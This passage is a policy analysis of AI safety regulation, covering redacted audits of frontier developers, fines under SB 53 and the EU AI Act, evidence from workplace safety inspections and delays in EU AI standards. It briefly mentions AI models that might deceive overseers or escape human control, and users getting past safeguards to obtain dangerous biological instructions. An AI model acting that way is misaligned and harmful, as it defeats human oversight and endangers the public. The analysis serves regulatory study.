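Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about compute and training, are commercially sensitive. Anthropic told METR that the redactions aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding this information is convenient for Anthropic, but the safety concern is also reasonable. If the redacted material explains how to double the speed of AI research, publishing it would help the least careful developer as much as any other.

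SB 315 similarly lets a developer redact an audit report to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to DLA Piper, the developer makes the redactions before it sends the report to the state, and the law gives no state body an explicit right to see the full version. The developer only has to keep the full version while it deploys the model and for five years afterwards. The attorney general might therefore have to decide whether a developer broke the law by reading a report from which the developer had removed the relevant passages.

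Anthropic's reasons justify keeping some evidence from the public and competitors, but they are poor reasons to keep it from a regulator that is legally bound to confidentiality. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A bank examiner keeps the bank's secrets from its rivals but, unlike METR, can demand its records and is backed by a government agency that can order the bank to change. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic decides whether a detail falls within the categories it may redact.

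Heavy redaction is avoidable. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything important to its conclusions.

### How to make the checks better

The evidence from Gujarat suggests that a government agency, rather than the developer, should choose the auditor. Illinois already has part of what this would require. According to Levi and colleagues, the state can charge large frontier developers a fee to cover the cost of running the act. Legislators could let the state assign auditors to developers and use a similar fee to pay the auditors a flat rate. Random assignment might be impractical with only a handful of developers and perhaps even fewer competent auditors, but it would not be necessary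 as long as a developer could not dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report.

Some AI audits would be harder to repeat than those in Gujarat, where a technician could take a second reading from the same chimney. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, points out that evaluators use inconsistent methods and may need a model's weights to reproduce a test, EconoTimes reports. Connecting the model to different software may also change the result. A second team with the same model and software could repeat a test of whether the model refuses dangerous requests, but the two teams might still disagree in good faith about whether the safeguards were good enough.

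In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to escape human control, so an auditor has little to audit against. She wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can debate it and develop standards. Her case is strongest for the risk of losing control of AI. Auditors can already check many other things, including whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported incidents on time and secured its models against theft. Where publishing the evidence would be dangerous, several competing teams of evaluators could examine it in confidence, which would allow some of the debate she wants.

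Legislators could also give officials a right to the evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could uncover the redacted findings once, but regulators need to see such evidence every year. Senator Maria Cantwell's October framework is closer to a lasting solution. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), NIST would set standards for frontier models, government and outside testers would continuously test the models, and independent auditors would confirm that developers met the standards. The framework does not yet have legislative text or a settled enforcement mechanism.

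Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including their funding, access and independence. Its comparison with bank examiners will be accurate only if Anthropic gives up the final say over what the government may read.

### What a breach costs

The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. A developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about ten and a half minutes.

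| Law | Maximum penalty | Maximum at $50 billion in revenue | Equivalent in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | 10.5 minutes |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, later violations | $3 million each | $3 million | 32 minutes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems and general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, usually whichever is higher | $1.5 billion | 11 days |
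| AI Act, banned practices | €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, usually whichever is higher | $3.5 billion | 26 days |

Suppose this developer has promised to repeat a failed safety test before launch, and the repeat would take a week. If the delay cost the developer 1% of a week's sales, it would lose almost $10 million. A company that cared only about the fine would launch on time and pay the $1 million. Under the AI Act, a one-in-ten chance of the maximum 3% fine would be an expected loss of $150 million, so the company would wait.

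Comparing maximum fines somewhat overstates the difference between the EU and the American states. Regulators seldom impose the maximum, and the American states could fine a developer for several violations at once. A public finding that a developer had lied about safety could also drive away customers and help people suing it. Still, the American fines alone are too small to matter much to the largest developers. Legislators could easily fix this by setting the maximum as a share of revenue, as the EU does.

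Regulators have had little time to enforce any of these laws against frontier developers. The RAISE Act and SB 315 do not take effect until January 2027, and the EU's AI Office has had its powers over general-purpose models only since August. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the office has opened confidential channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other firms' models. These channels could be valuable, because an employee may know about a skipped test that no auditor would find. Enforcement will also depend on whether member states give their national authorities enough staff and money.

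SB 53 took effect in January 2026. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework appeared to require for a model with such strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. An auditor could have established which safeguards OpenAI used, but not which reading of the framework was correct. The dispute is another reason for the state to require measurable thresholds in frameworks.

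## Does complying with standards make anything safer, and at what cost?

An honest audit can show whether a firm followed a standard, but not whether following it prevented harm. To find that out, researchers have to compare firms that complied with similar firms that did not. They have done this in factories, where injuries are common enough to compare, and have mostly found modest benefits. Evidence about rare disasters is much weaker, and research on AI has barely begun.

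### Safety inspections

California's workplace safety regulator used to choose some firms in dangerous industries at random for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that the regulator had not chosen. Relative to the others, the inspected firms' injury rates fell by 9.4% and their injury costs fell by 26%. The 9.4% estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1% to 17.7%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced firms' employment or sales.

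The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title as the study, rates this causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw, so they picked comparison firms by industry, region and size. Inspectors also had some discretion over which selected firms to visit. But injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections, so the inspections probably caused at least part of the drop.

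A federal programme run by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) chose workplaces to inspect by lottery. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, describes a study of 13,251 of the country's most hazardous workplaces. Those selected had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, counted over the year of selection and the next three. Inspectors reached only about 80% of them, so an actual inspection reduced these injuries by about 4%, or 0.8 per workplace. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, slightly above the usual 5% cut-off.

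That estimate is conservative, because inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces not selected in the lottery. Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later analysed the programme in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* and estimated that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

Johnson and his co-authors also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where it expected inspections to prevent the most. Inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries would have prevented nearly as many. A regulator that can estimate how dangerous workplaces are, but not how much inspections would help, may therefore lose little by inspecting the most dangerous ones.

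These findings could carry over to AI systems whose mistakes are frequent and easy to count. A national authority could inspect randomly chosen makers of hiring software and compare their error rates a year later with those of makers it had not inspected. The effect may be much larger or smaller, because an inspector can spot a missing machine guard more easily than a biased model.

### Procedures on paper and in practice

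California also requires employers to run an injury prevention programme, which makes a process standard compulsory. Insurance Journal (2012) reports on a study of this rule by RAND, a research organisation. Where inspectors penalised employers for failing to carry out specific parts of the programme, such as training workers or investigating accidents, injuries fell by about 20% over the next two years. But inspectors imposed these penalties in only about 5% of inspections. In another 20%, they penalised the employer only for having no written programme, and the fine was $150.

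Some of the 20% fall may have happened anyway, since inspectors often arrive after an unusually bad year. Still, the result suggests that officials enforcing EN 18286 should check whether a firm investigates its incidents, not just whether it has a procedure for doing so.

The study also allows a rough comparison of costs and benefits. According to Insurance Journal, most estimates of the value of preventing a work injury fall between $15,000 and $50,000. Preventing 0.8 injuries was therefore worth $12,000 to $40,000, before subtracting what the employer spent on repairs, while the average federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400.

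ISO 9001 is the older standard most similar to EN 18286. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Those that adopted ISO 9001 were much less likely to go out of business, and the survivors grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not. Firms choose whether to adopt the standard, so better management may explain some of the difference. EN 18286 might improve safety more, because it aims at meeting safety and other legal requirements, while ISO 9001 aims at satisfying customers.

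A standard aimed directly at safety does not guarantee a large effect either. *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program* (Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) compared 1,680 Ontario firms that had joined such a programme with matched firms that had not. Over the whole period, it found no statistically significant fall in injuries that kept people off work. With COVID-19 cases excluded, injuries fell by 9% among firms that joined in the first year and 11% among those in the second. Manufacturers improved by 19%, but construction firms, healthcare firms and smaller firms showed no clear improvement. Excluding COVID-19 is reasonable because the programme was not designed for a pandemic, but with so many subgroups, a few good results could arise by chance.

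### Making firms plan

Laws that make AI developers write and follow their own safety frameworks have a precedent in American pollution law. In the 1990s, 14 states began requiring factories to review how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce the risk, but did not prescribe a method or set a target. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared just over 31,000 factories inside and outside these states. Factories under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by more and did more to prevent pollution at its source. Requiring firms to plan can therefore change what they do even when the government doesn't require a particular result.

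Part of the improvement may exist only in the factories' own reports. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research project behind Bennear's paper, says that reporting thresholds may account for up to 40% of the decline in Massachusetts. Suppose a plant must report a chemical only if it uses more than 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, its reported releases fall to zero while its real releases barely change.

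Thresholds can even increase the danger. *Considerations for Choosing a Regulatory Design*, part of a US National Academies study of high-hazard industries, describes small firms that stored hazardous chemicals off-site, some in unsafe conditions, to stay below a legal limit. Similarly, an AI developer that stops training just short of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold would not appear in the regulator's figures, though its model would be about as dangerous as one trained just past it.

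According to the same EPA-funded project, planning laws are more likely to achieve a given reduction in risk more cheaply than other rules when firms differ greatly, the risk is hard to measure, officials would need a lot of information to write conventional rules, and nobody is sure how large the risk is. Frontier AI fits this description very well, although this shows only that planning laws may be better than the alternatives. The National Academies warn that the benefits may fade, because managers fix the easy problems first and planning can then turn into paperwork, which some people in the offshore oil industry call "pencil-whipping".

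### Disasters too rare to count

Chemical explosions are a closer parallel to catastrophic AI risk than ordinary factory injuries are. In 1992 OSHA required chemical plants to adopt systems for managing process safety. The agency predicted that by the sixth to tenth years the rule would reduce risk by 80% and prevent 264 deaths a year. *Predicting and Confirming the Effectiveness of Systems* (Rosenthal, Kleindorfer and Elliott, 2006) found that the evidence available by then did not support this prediction. American records for 1995 to 1999 showed no statistically significant trend in accidents or injuries. European records of major accidents showed no significant fall over 10 to 20 years, despite similar rules.

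Rosenthal and colleagues still think good management prevents disasters, and they suspect that many firms' management systems did not work. Neither the American nor the European rules gave inspectors a way to tell in advance whether a system was effective. Alternatively, the rules may have helped a little, but the data were too sparse to show it. The American records came from a reporting scheme that had its own safety rule. Plants did not have to follow that rule until June 1999, so the records are a poor test of it.

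Regulators also can't safely treat a low rate of ordinary injuries as evidence that a disaster is unlikely. In April 2010, managers from BP and Transocean visited the Deepwater Horizon oil rig to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. The rig exploded that evening and 11 people died. The National Academies say that, in offshore work generally, preventing foreseeable workplace injuries may have little effect on the causes of explosions and fires. Similarly, a chatbot that seldom insults its users could still help one of them build a weapon.

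### The Boeing 737 MAX

A firm can also go through a demanding certification process and still build a deadly product. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that relied on one sensor at a time. MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down and kept doing so after the pilots corrected it.

Aviation's rule against catastrophic single failures should have prevented Boeing from relying on one sensor. But Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic", which made a single sensor acceptable. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. According to the congressional committee that investigated the crashes, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond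 in a simulator in 2012. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, certified the aircraft in 2017.

In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. But complete honesty might not have exposed the bad assumption about how pilots behave, because that assumption was consistent with the FAA's own guidance. The error went uncorrected through the paperwork, from the first assessment to the finished aircraft.

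Makers of AI could easily repeat this mistake. A provider of hiring software might classify wrongful rejections as a minor problem because recruiters will review them. But a recruiter who approves 500 rejections an hour isn't really reviewing them. A process standard can require the provider to document its assumption about review, but someone still has to watch recruiters at work to check it.

Despite the crashes, fatal accidents per flight have fallen more than tenfold since 1970, probably in part because of stricter certification, better engines and better training. Investigators can also recover wreckage and flight recorders after a crash, which is how they found the fault. If an AI model helped someone carry out a biological attack, there might be no comparable record, or the company might never learn that its model was involved.

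### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing their models before release and protecting them from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

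A company that scored zero may still have excellent security for its models and not have disclosed it. Many of the commitments were also too vague to establish exactly what would satisfy them. The study's most useful finding may be that the White House created no way to monitor what companies did or report it to the public. More than two years later, outsiders still could not say with confidence which promises the companies had kept.

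Evidence from 2026 on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks consists mostly of individual disputes, such as the Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI. Resolving these disputes would show only whether a company did what it had said it would do.

Nobody has yet published a study linking compliance with an AI safety standard to fewer harms. The laws are new, and most of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The harms are also hard to count. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals' use of AI for fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. Without figures from before a law took effect, researchers cannot compare harms before and after it. If the law also requires companies to report incidents, the recorded number may rise even if fewer incidents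 occur.

Compliance can only help if someone knows what firms should do. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems on which scientists lack consensus from those where firms have failed to apply methods that experts already agree on. A standard could get more firms to adopt a proven way of securing a model against theft. But if nobody has a reliable test for whether a model would deceive its overseers, requiring every developer to test for this would produce more reports and might not make models any safer.

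### What compliance costs

When it proposed the AI Act in 2021, the European Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system, which it assumed cost €170,000. Verification would add €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the supplier's total to at most €14,500, or about 8.5% of the system's price. The organisation using the system would spend another €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

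The supporting study also estimated that a developer that did none of the required work already would pay about €29,000 per system. A firm with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, used these figures to argue that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. It said that a firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000.

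Some of the consultants replied that the think tank had treated their worst case as the normal one. Many software firms already test their products and keep records, and some have a quality management system. This is a fair objection to the €31 billion estimate, but it doesn't apply to a new company that has none of these things. Both sides were also estimating the cost of following standards that nobody had yet written.

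Small firms complain most about compliance because many of its costs are fixed. A quality management system costs much the same whether a firm has ten customers or ten thousand. Suppose one costs €250,000 to set up and €70,000 a year to run, or €600,000 over five years. That averages €120,000 a year, which is 12% of revenue for a firm with yearly sales of €1 million and 0.06% for a firm with €200 million. The AI Act lets small firms meet some of the requirements in a simplified form, but this still takes staff time. The Ontario study found no clear benefit at smaller firms, so they may spend a larger share of their revenue on compliance and get less safety from it.

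For frontier developers, an outside check costs little. METR's study of Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks, which would cost only about €210,000 even at €400,000 per person per year. Developers spend far more on testing models, building safeguards and answering the evaluators' questions, and delays can cost them even more.

### When a standard saves money

A standard can also lower a firm's costs by making clear what the law requires. Suppose a maker of hiring software has to guess what "appropriate" accuracy means, and faces a 20% chance that an authority will order a redesign costing €500,000. Its expected loss is €100,000. If following a precise standard costs €60,000 and reduces that chance to 5%, the firm's total expected cost falls to €85,000, a saving of €15,000. Following the standard may also help the firm win customers and investors, who worry about the same uncertainty.

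Small gas companies in the United States made a similar argument when the federal pipeline regulator required them to write their own safety management programmes. According to the National Academies, many complained that they had too few engineers and said they would rather have rules that specified what to do. Large pipeline operators preferred the flexibility. A process standard that is ideal for OpenAI may therefore be a burden for a startup with eight employees.

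More specific standards provide more certainty. A firm that picks its own pass mark under draft EN 18286 may still wonder whether an authority will find it too lax. A numerical threshold, such as the 20% gap between groups that Pouget and Zuhdi suggested, would remove more of this doubt and let researchers compare firms on the same measure.

### How much safety would €100 million have to buy?

Suppose ten frontier developers each spend €10 million a year complying with a safety standard, for a total of €100 million. The standard is meant to prevent a disaster that would cause €100 billion of harm. To pay for itself, it must reduce the yearly chance of that disaster by at least 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1% of €100 billion is €100 million.

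Whether this is a lot to ask depends on how likely the disaster was in the first place.

| Yearly chance without the standard | Yearly chance needed to break even | Share of the risk the standard must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.05% | Impossible | More than all of it |

If the chance is 1%, the standard has to remove a tenth of the risk, which is close to the reduction in injuries that inspections achieved in California. That similarity is no evidence that a frontier standard would succeed, because the California study covered injuries that inspectors understood, while the standard would address disasters that have never happened.

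The answer also depends on the assumed costs and harms. If the standard delayed useful products and the delays cost society another €900 million a year, it would have to reduce the chance of disaster by one percentage point to be worthwhile. If the disaster would cause €1 trillion of harm, a reduction of only 0.01 points would justify the original €100 million. Any ordinary fraud or hacking that the standard prevented would also count in its favour.

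No current evidence could confirm a fall in the annual risk of disaster from 1% to 0.9%, because a year without a disaster is likely at either level. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 150,000 years of records with the standard and another 150,000 without it. Judging by its reported effects, the federal inspection study covered roughly a quarter of a million serious injuries, and it still could not quite confirm a 3% reduction. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) notes that rules requiring management systems usually do not require firms to show that they have reduced the risk of disaster, and that this would be particularly hard to show.

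Regulators could learn more by counting near misses. The National Academies' *Summary Assessment* suggests that regulators and firms work together to track events that might precede a disaster. Frontier developers could record each time someone got past a model's safeguards and obtained dangerous biological instructions. If this happened 2,000 times a year under the old rules and 1,800 times under the new ones, and if usage was similar and detection equally good, the drop would be too large to attribute to chance.

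Even then, the chance of an outbreak might not have fallen by a tenth. The 200 attempts that the new rules stopped might all have come from curious amateurs, and the one person able to use the instructions might still have got through. The National Academies accept that near misses may not match the risk of disaster closely enough to base enforceable limits on them, but think tracking near misses could still help regulators see whether their rules are having any effect.

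## What happens when the standards are late or out of date?

The AI Act's duties for hiring software, credit scoring and most other high-risk uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them, largely because most of the standards that firms were supposed to follow did not exist. A standard can also stay in force long after the technology has changed. A government that relies on standards has to prepare for both problems, and some remedies for one make the other worse.

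### How the EU postponed its own law

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act became law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects for the standards to cover, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The two bodies missed their April 2025 deadline.

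The Commission revised its request in June 2025. The European Parliament's research service gives the new deadline as August 2025, but the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a set of slides that the drafting committee prepared for member states, gives it as August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both dates for nearly all the standards. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that by July 2026 they had published EN 18286, on quality management, but that the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment were all still drafts.

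In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of the law's duties to the availability of standards. According to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's researchers, makers of hiring software and other systems on the Annex III list would have had six months to comply once the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available. Makers of AI for regulated products, such as lifts, would have had twelve months. Without that confirmation, the duties would still have started on 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second.

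Legislators kept those two dates and dropped the trigger. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and the Council followed on 29 June. The European Union's Regulation 2026/1744 is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Dropping the trigger did not push the duties past the dates the Commission had proposed, but it removed the chance that they would start earlier. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the tools were ready, hiring software would have had to comply from July 2027, five months earlier than it now must.

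The Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal in October 2026, about three months after CEN and CENELEC published it. If the Commission reviews the other standards as quickly, CEN and CENELEC must publish them by about the start of September 2027 for firms to have the presumption of conformity when the duties begin. Even then, a firm that waited for the citation would have almost no time to change its product.

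### Why the work was slow

A European standard needs broad agreement. More than 20 countries have experts on JTC 21, the joint CEN and CENELEC committee that drafts the AI standards. A draft normally goes through a working group, then a public enquiry in which national bodies and other interested parties can comment, and then a formal vote. The committee told the Council of the European Union that agreement took time, that the subjects were technically complex, and that many of its experts had never drafted a standard.

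In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted an exceptional shortcut, described in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. A standard could skip the formal vote if its public enquiry went well, and the committee would address any comments from the enquiry in the next version. This saves months, but CEN and CENELEC may publish a standard with faults that reviewers have already pointed out. A firm could then claim the presumption of conformity for following a clause that the committee planned to correct.

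The science was also immature. A standards committee can usually write down what good engineers already do, but Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, points out that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no established practice. JTC 21 also could not simply adopt international standards. The Commission considered ISO/IEC 42001 a poor match for the AI Act's requirements on quality management, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) reports that JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards jointly with ISO and IEC.

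Rights are even harder to turn into technical clauses. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs, and 500 of the men and 300 of the women are qualified. Software that makes no mistakes selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.60, which American regulators would treat as a sign of possible discrimination. Software that selects 40% of each group must turn away at least 100 qualified men and accept at least 100 unqualified women. A fairness clause therefore has to specify whether equal selection rates or accurate decisions matter more, and someone also has to ask whether the test of who is "qualified" was fair to women, but engineers have no special authority to answer either question.

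These difficulties may explain why the standard on quality management came first. Experts can agree that a firm should keep its test results without agreeing on which results are good enough.

The Commission could do little to hurry the committee. Its officials attend meetings and can warn of problems, but they do not write the drafts. In a letter answering questions about the AI standards, the European Commission (2025) said it could only review finished standards and decide whether to endorse them.

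### Was the delay necessary?

Without a standard, each firm has to defend its own reading of the law, and some lose the option of assessing their own products. In Smith's example, nearly all manufacturers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessments because there were no harmonised cybersecurity standards until 2025. SME United, which represents small businesses, wanted the AI Act's duties to wait for the standards because small firms would struggle most without them. Several member states had also been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act, so better standards alone would not have made the Act ready.

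But if a law takes effect only once standards are ready, the people who write them can postpone it. Two telecommunications groups, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the high-risk duties to start a year after the standards were in place. Suppose complying would cost a company €2 million a year. Paying an expert €150,000 to prolong the committee's arguments by six months would save it a net €850,000. The slow progress of the AI standards has innocent explanations, but legislators should not create this incentive. They were right to choose fixed dates, which the Computer & Communications Industry Association also wanted.

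A fixed date gets firms to prepare only if they expect it to hold. Legislators already postponed the original date, which was also fixed, when the standards were late. If most of the standards are still missing in the autumn of 2027, the firms that have prepared least will ask for another postponement, and firms that spent money to be ready on time will have learned that waiting would have been cheaper.

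The 16-month delay also exempted more systems. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its maker significantly changes the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts selling a hiring program to private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged for years, while a competitor that launches a similar one in January 2028 must meet every requirement. Many of the newly exempt systems will lose the exemption quickly because software changes often, but the rule still gives companies a reason to leave a faulty design unchanged.

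The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million a year in administrative costs. It did no separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical, so legislators had little to weigh this saving against. If the saving is €136 million, the midpoint, and each wrongful rejection is assumed to cost €2,000, the delay would do more harm than good if the rules would have prevented more than 68,000 wrongful rejections a year, but nobody knows whether they would have. Consumer and civil society groups opposed the delay, and they had reason to complain that the calculation left out the people at risk.

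The EU's New Approach also counts against the delay, because under it essential requirements should be enforceable without any standard. A law that cannot be applied until the standards arrive does not meet that condition. Some requirements, such as "appropriate" accuracy, probably did need more detail. But legal certainty did not require postponing every duty. Firms can keep logs and write technical documentation without a standard, so legislators could have started those duties in August 2026 while holding back fines for breaches of the vaguer ones.

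### Standards that no longer fit

The need for agreement also makes standards slow to change. According to Smith, Europe's main cement standard has been under revision for over a decade, and AI is harder to standardize than cement.

An outdated standard can do harm. In 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop making people change their passwords at regular intervals, because people who have to do so tend to choose weaker ones. The edition of the payment card industry's security standard that was in force until 2024 still required a change every 90 days, so a company that followed NIST's advice risked failing its audit.

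EN 18286 took 38 months from the Commission's request to publication. Epoch AI forecasts that the largest training runs will grow by a factor of 4.6 a year, which would make them about 125 times larger over that time. Developers release models far more often than committees publish standards. In 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.2 in November, while OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in June to GPT-6.2 in November. If a committee had started work on a test when Mythos Preview appeared and taken as long as EN 18286 did, it would publish the test in mid-2029.

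A standard's tests go out of date much faster than some of its other clauses. A duty to investigate serious incidents makes as much sense for Mythos 5.2 as for a program from 2016. But a test of a chatbot's answers to single questions is little help to an inspector assessing a system that works for hours with access to a company's files. Even a maker of hiring software may face this problem, because it may build on a general-purpose model that the developer replaces twice a year.

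Process standards last longer than performance standards, partly because they demand less. Numerical limits go out of date sooner, which is a poor reason to avoid them, but they should be put where officials can change them quickly. As long as an outdated standard remains cited, an authority that has noticed a new danger must still rebut the presumption of conformity for systems that meet the standard.

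The Commission has proposed a law to replace the EU's 2012 regulation on standardisation. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) writes for OpenForum Europe, which supports open-source software and welcomes the proposal. The problems she lists with the old system include limited adaptation to fast-moving technologies, particularly software, and uncertainty about the legal status of harmonised standards.

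### Common specifications and codes of practice

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write common specifications itself if CEN and CENELEC miss their deadline or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. It can do this only if no suitable standard is likely to appear in the Official Journal within a reasonable time. The Commission must consult an advisory forum, and representatives of the member states vote on the text. A firm that departs from the specifications must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

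The Commission has written detailed specifications before. Those it adopted in 2022 for high-risk laboratory tests include numerical limits. For example, a test that screens blood donors for HIV antibodies must correctly clear at least 99.5% of uninfected donors. But virologists already knew how to measure this. The Commission could similarly limit how much hiring software's results may differ between men and women, but setting limits this way could not produce a reliable test for whether a model will deceive its users.

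Common specifications make it clear who is responsible for a bad rule, since voters can blame the Commission and their governments. But they give firms less certainty over time, because the Commission must repeal them once the Official Journal cites a harmonised standard on the same subject. A firm that redesigned its product around one measure of fairness might then have to switch to another. A generous transition period would solve most of this. The larger problem so far is that the Commission has also been slow. The recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 list common specifications among the delays that made the postponement necessary.

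A code of practice is faster to produce than a standard. Independent experts began drafting the Code for general-purpose models in the autumn of 2024 and finished in July 2025, in about a quarter of the time that EN 18286 took. But developers who follow the Code have less legal certainty, because they get no presumption of conformity. Regulation 2026/1744 removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal implementing act, on the ground that their legal effect is too limited to need one. This makes a code easier to revise, but gives member states one fewer chance to examine the text and object.

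The Code was supposed to fill a gap until standards arrived. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's researchers. If a standard requested in January 2027 took as long as EN 18286, it would be ready in early 2030. Until then the Code will need regular updates, and the Commission should publish a timetable for them so that revisions do not depend on developers' goodwill.

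### Which edition does the law mean?

A law can refer to a particular edition of a standard (a dated reference) or to whichever edition is the latest (an undated one). The EU's Official Journal uses dated references for harmonised standards, and American federal agencies normally use dated references too. With a dated reference, firms know exactly which edition to follow, but officials may neglect to update the reference. An American workplace safety rule from the 1970s required overhead cranes to meet a 1967 standard, and half a century later it still referred to that edition.

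An undated reference prevents this, but it saves less time than one might expect. Suppose a committee settles the technical content of each edition a year before publishing it, and officials take another year to adopt that edition into law.

| Committee publishes a new edition | Oldest content in force, undated reference | Oldest content in force, dated reference |
|---|---|---|
| Every five years | 6 years | 7 years |
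| Every two years | 3 years | 4 years |
| Every year | 2 years | 3 years |

Switching to an undated reference saves one year, while revising the standard every two years instead of every five saves three. The undated reference also reduces accountability, because the committee could weaken a requirement without the agreement of any elected official. The American rule on toys, under which a new edition becomes binding unless the regulator rejects it, is a good compromise. For AI, the government could shorten the 180-day wait and publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting each new edition.

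Regulators can also let firms follow newer standards before the law is updated. American workplace inspectors generally do not penalise an employer for breaking an old rule if it follows a newer standard that protects workers at least as well. Something similar happened with medical devices in Europe. Smith reports that delays in citing new standards there led to an approach based on "state-of-the-art" standards. The firm can use the better method, but it depends on an official agreeing that the method is better.

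An expiry date would force someone to review an old standard. The Official Journal's citation of EN 18286 could, for instance, lapse after three years unless the Commission renewed it. But if the committee took another 38 months to revise the standard, it would miss that date by two months even if it started on the day of the citation, and firms would face the same uncertainty that led to the postponement of the Act. A milder version would let firms keep using an expired standard as evidence of compliance, as they can use the Code now, but authorities would no longer have to presume that meeting it was enough.

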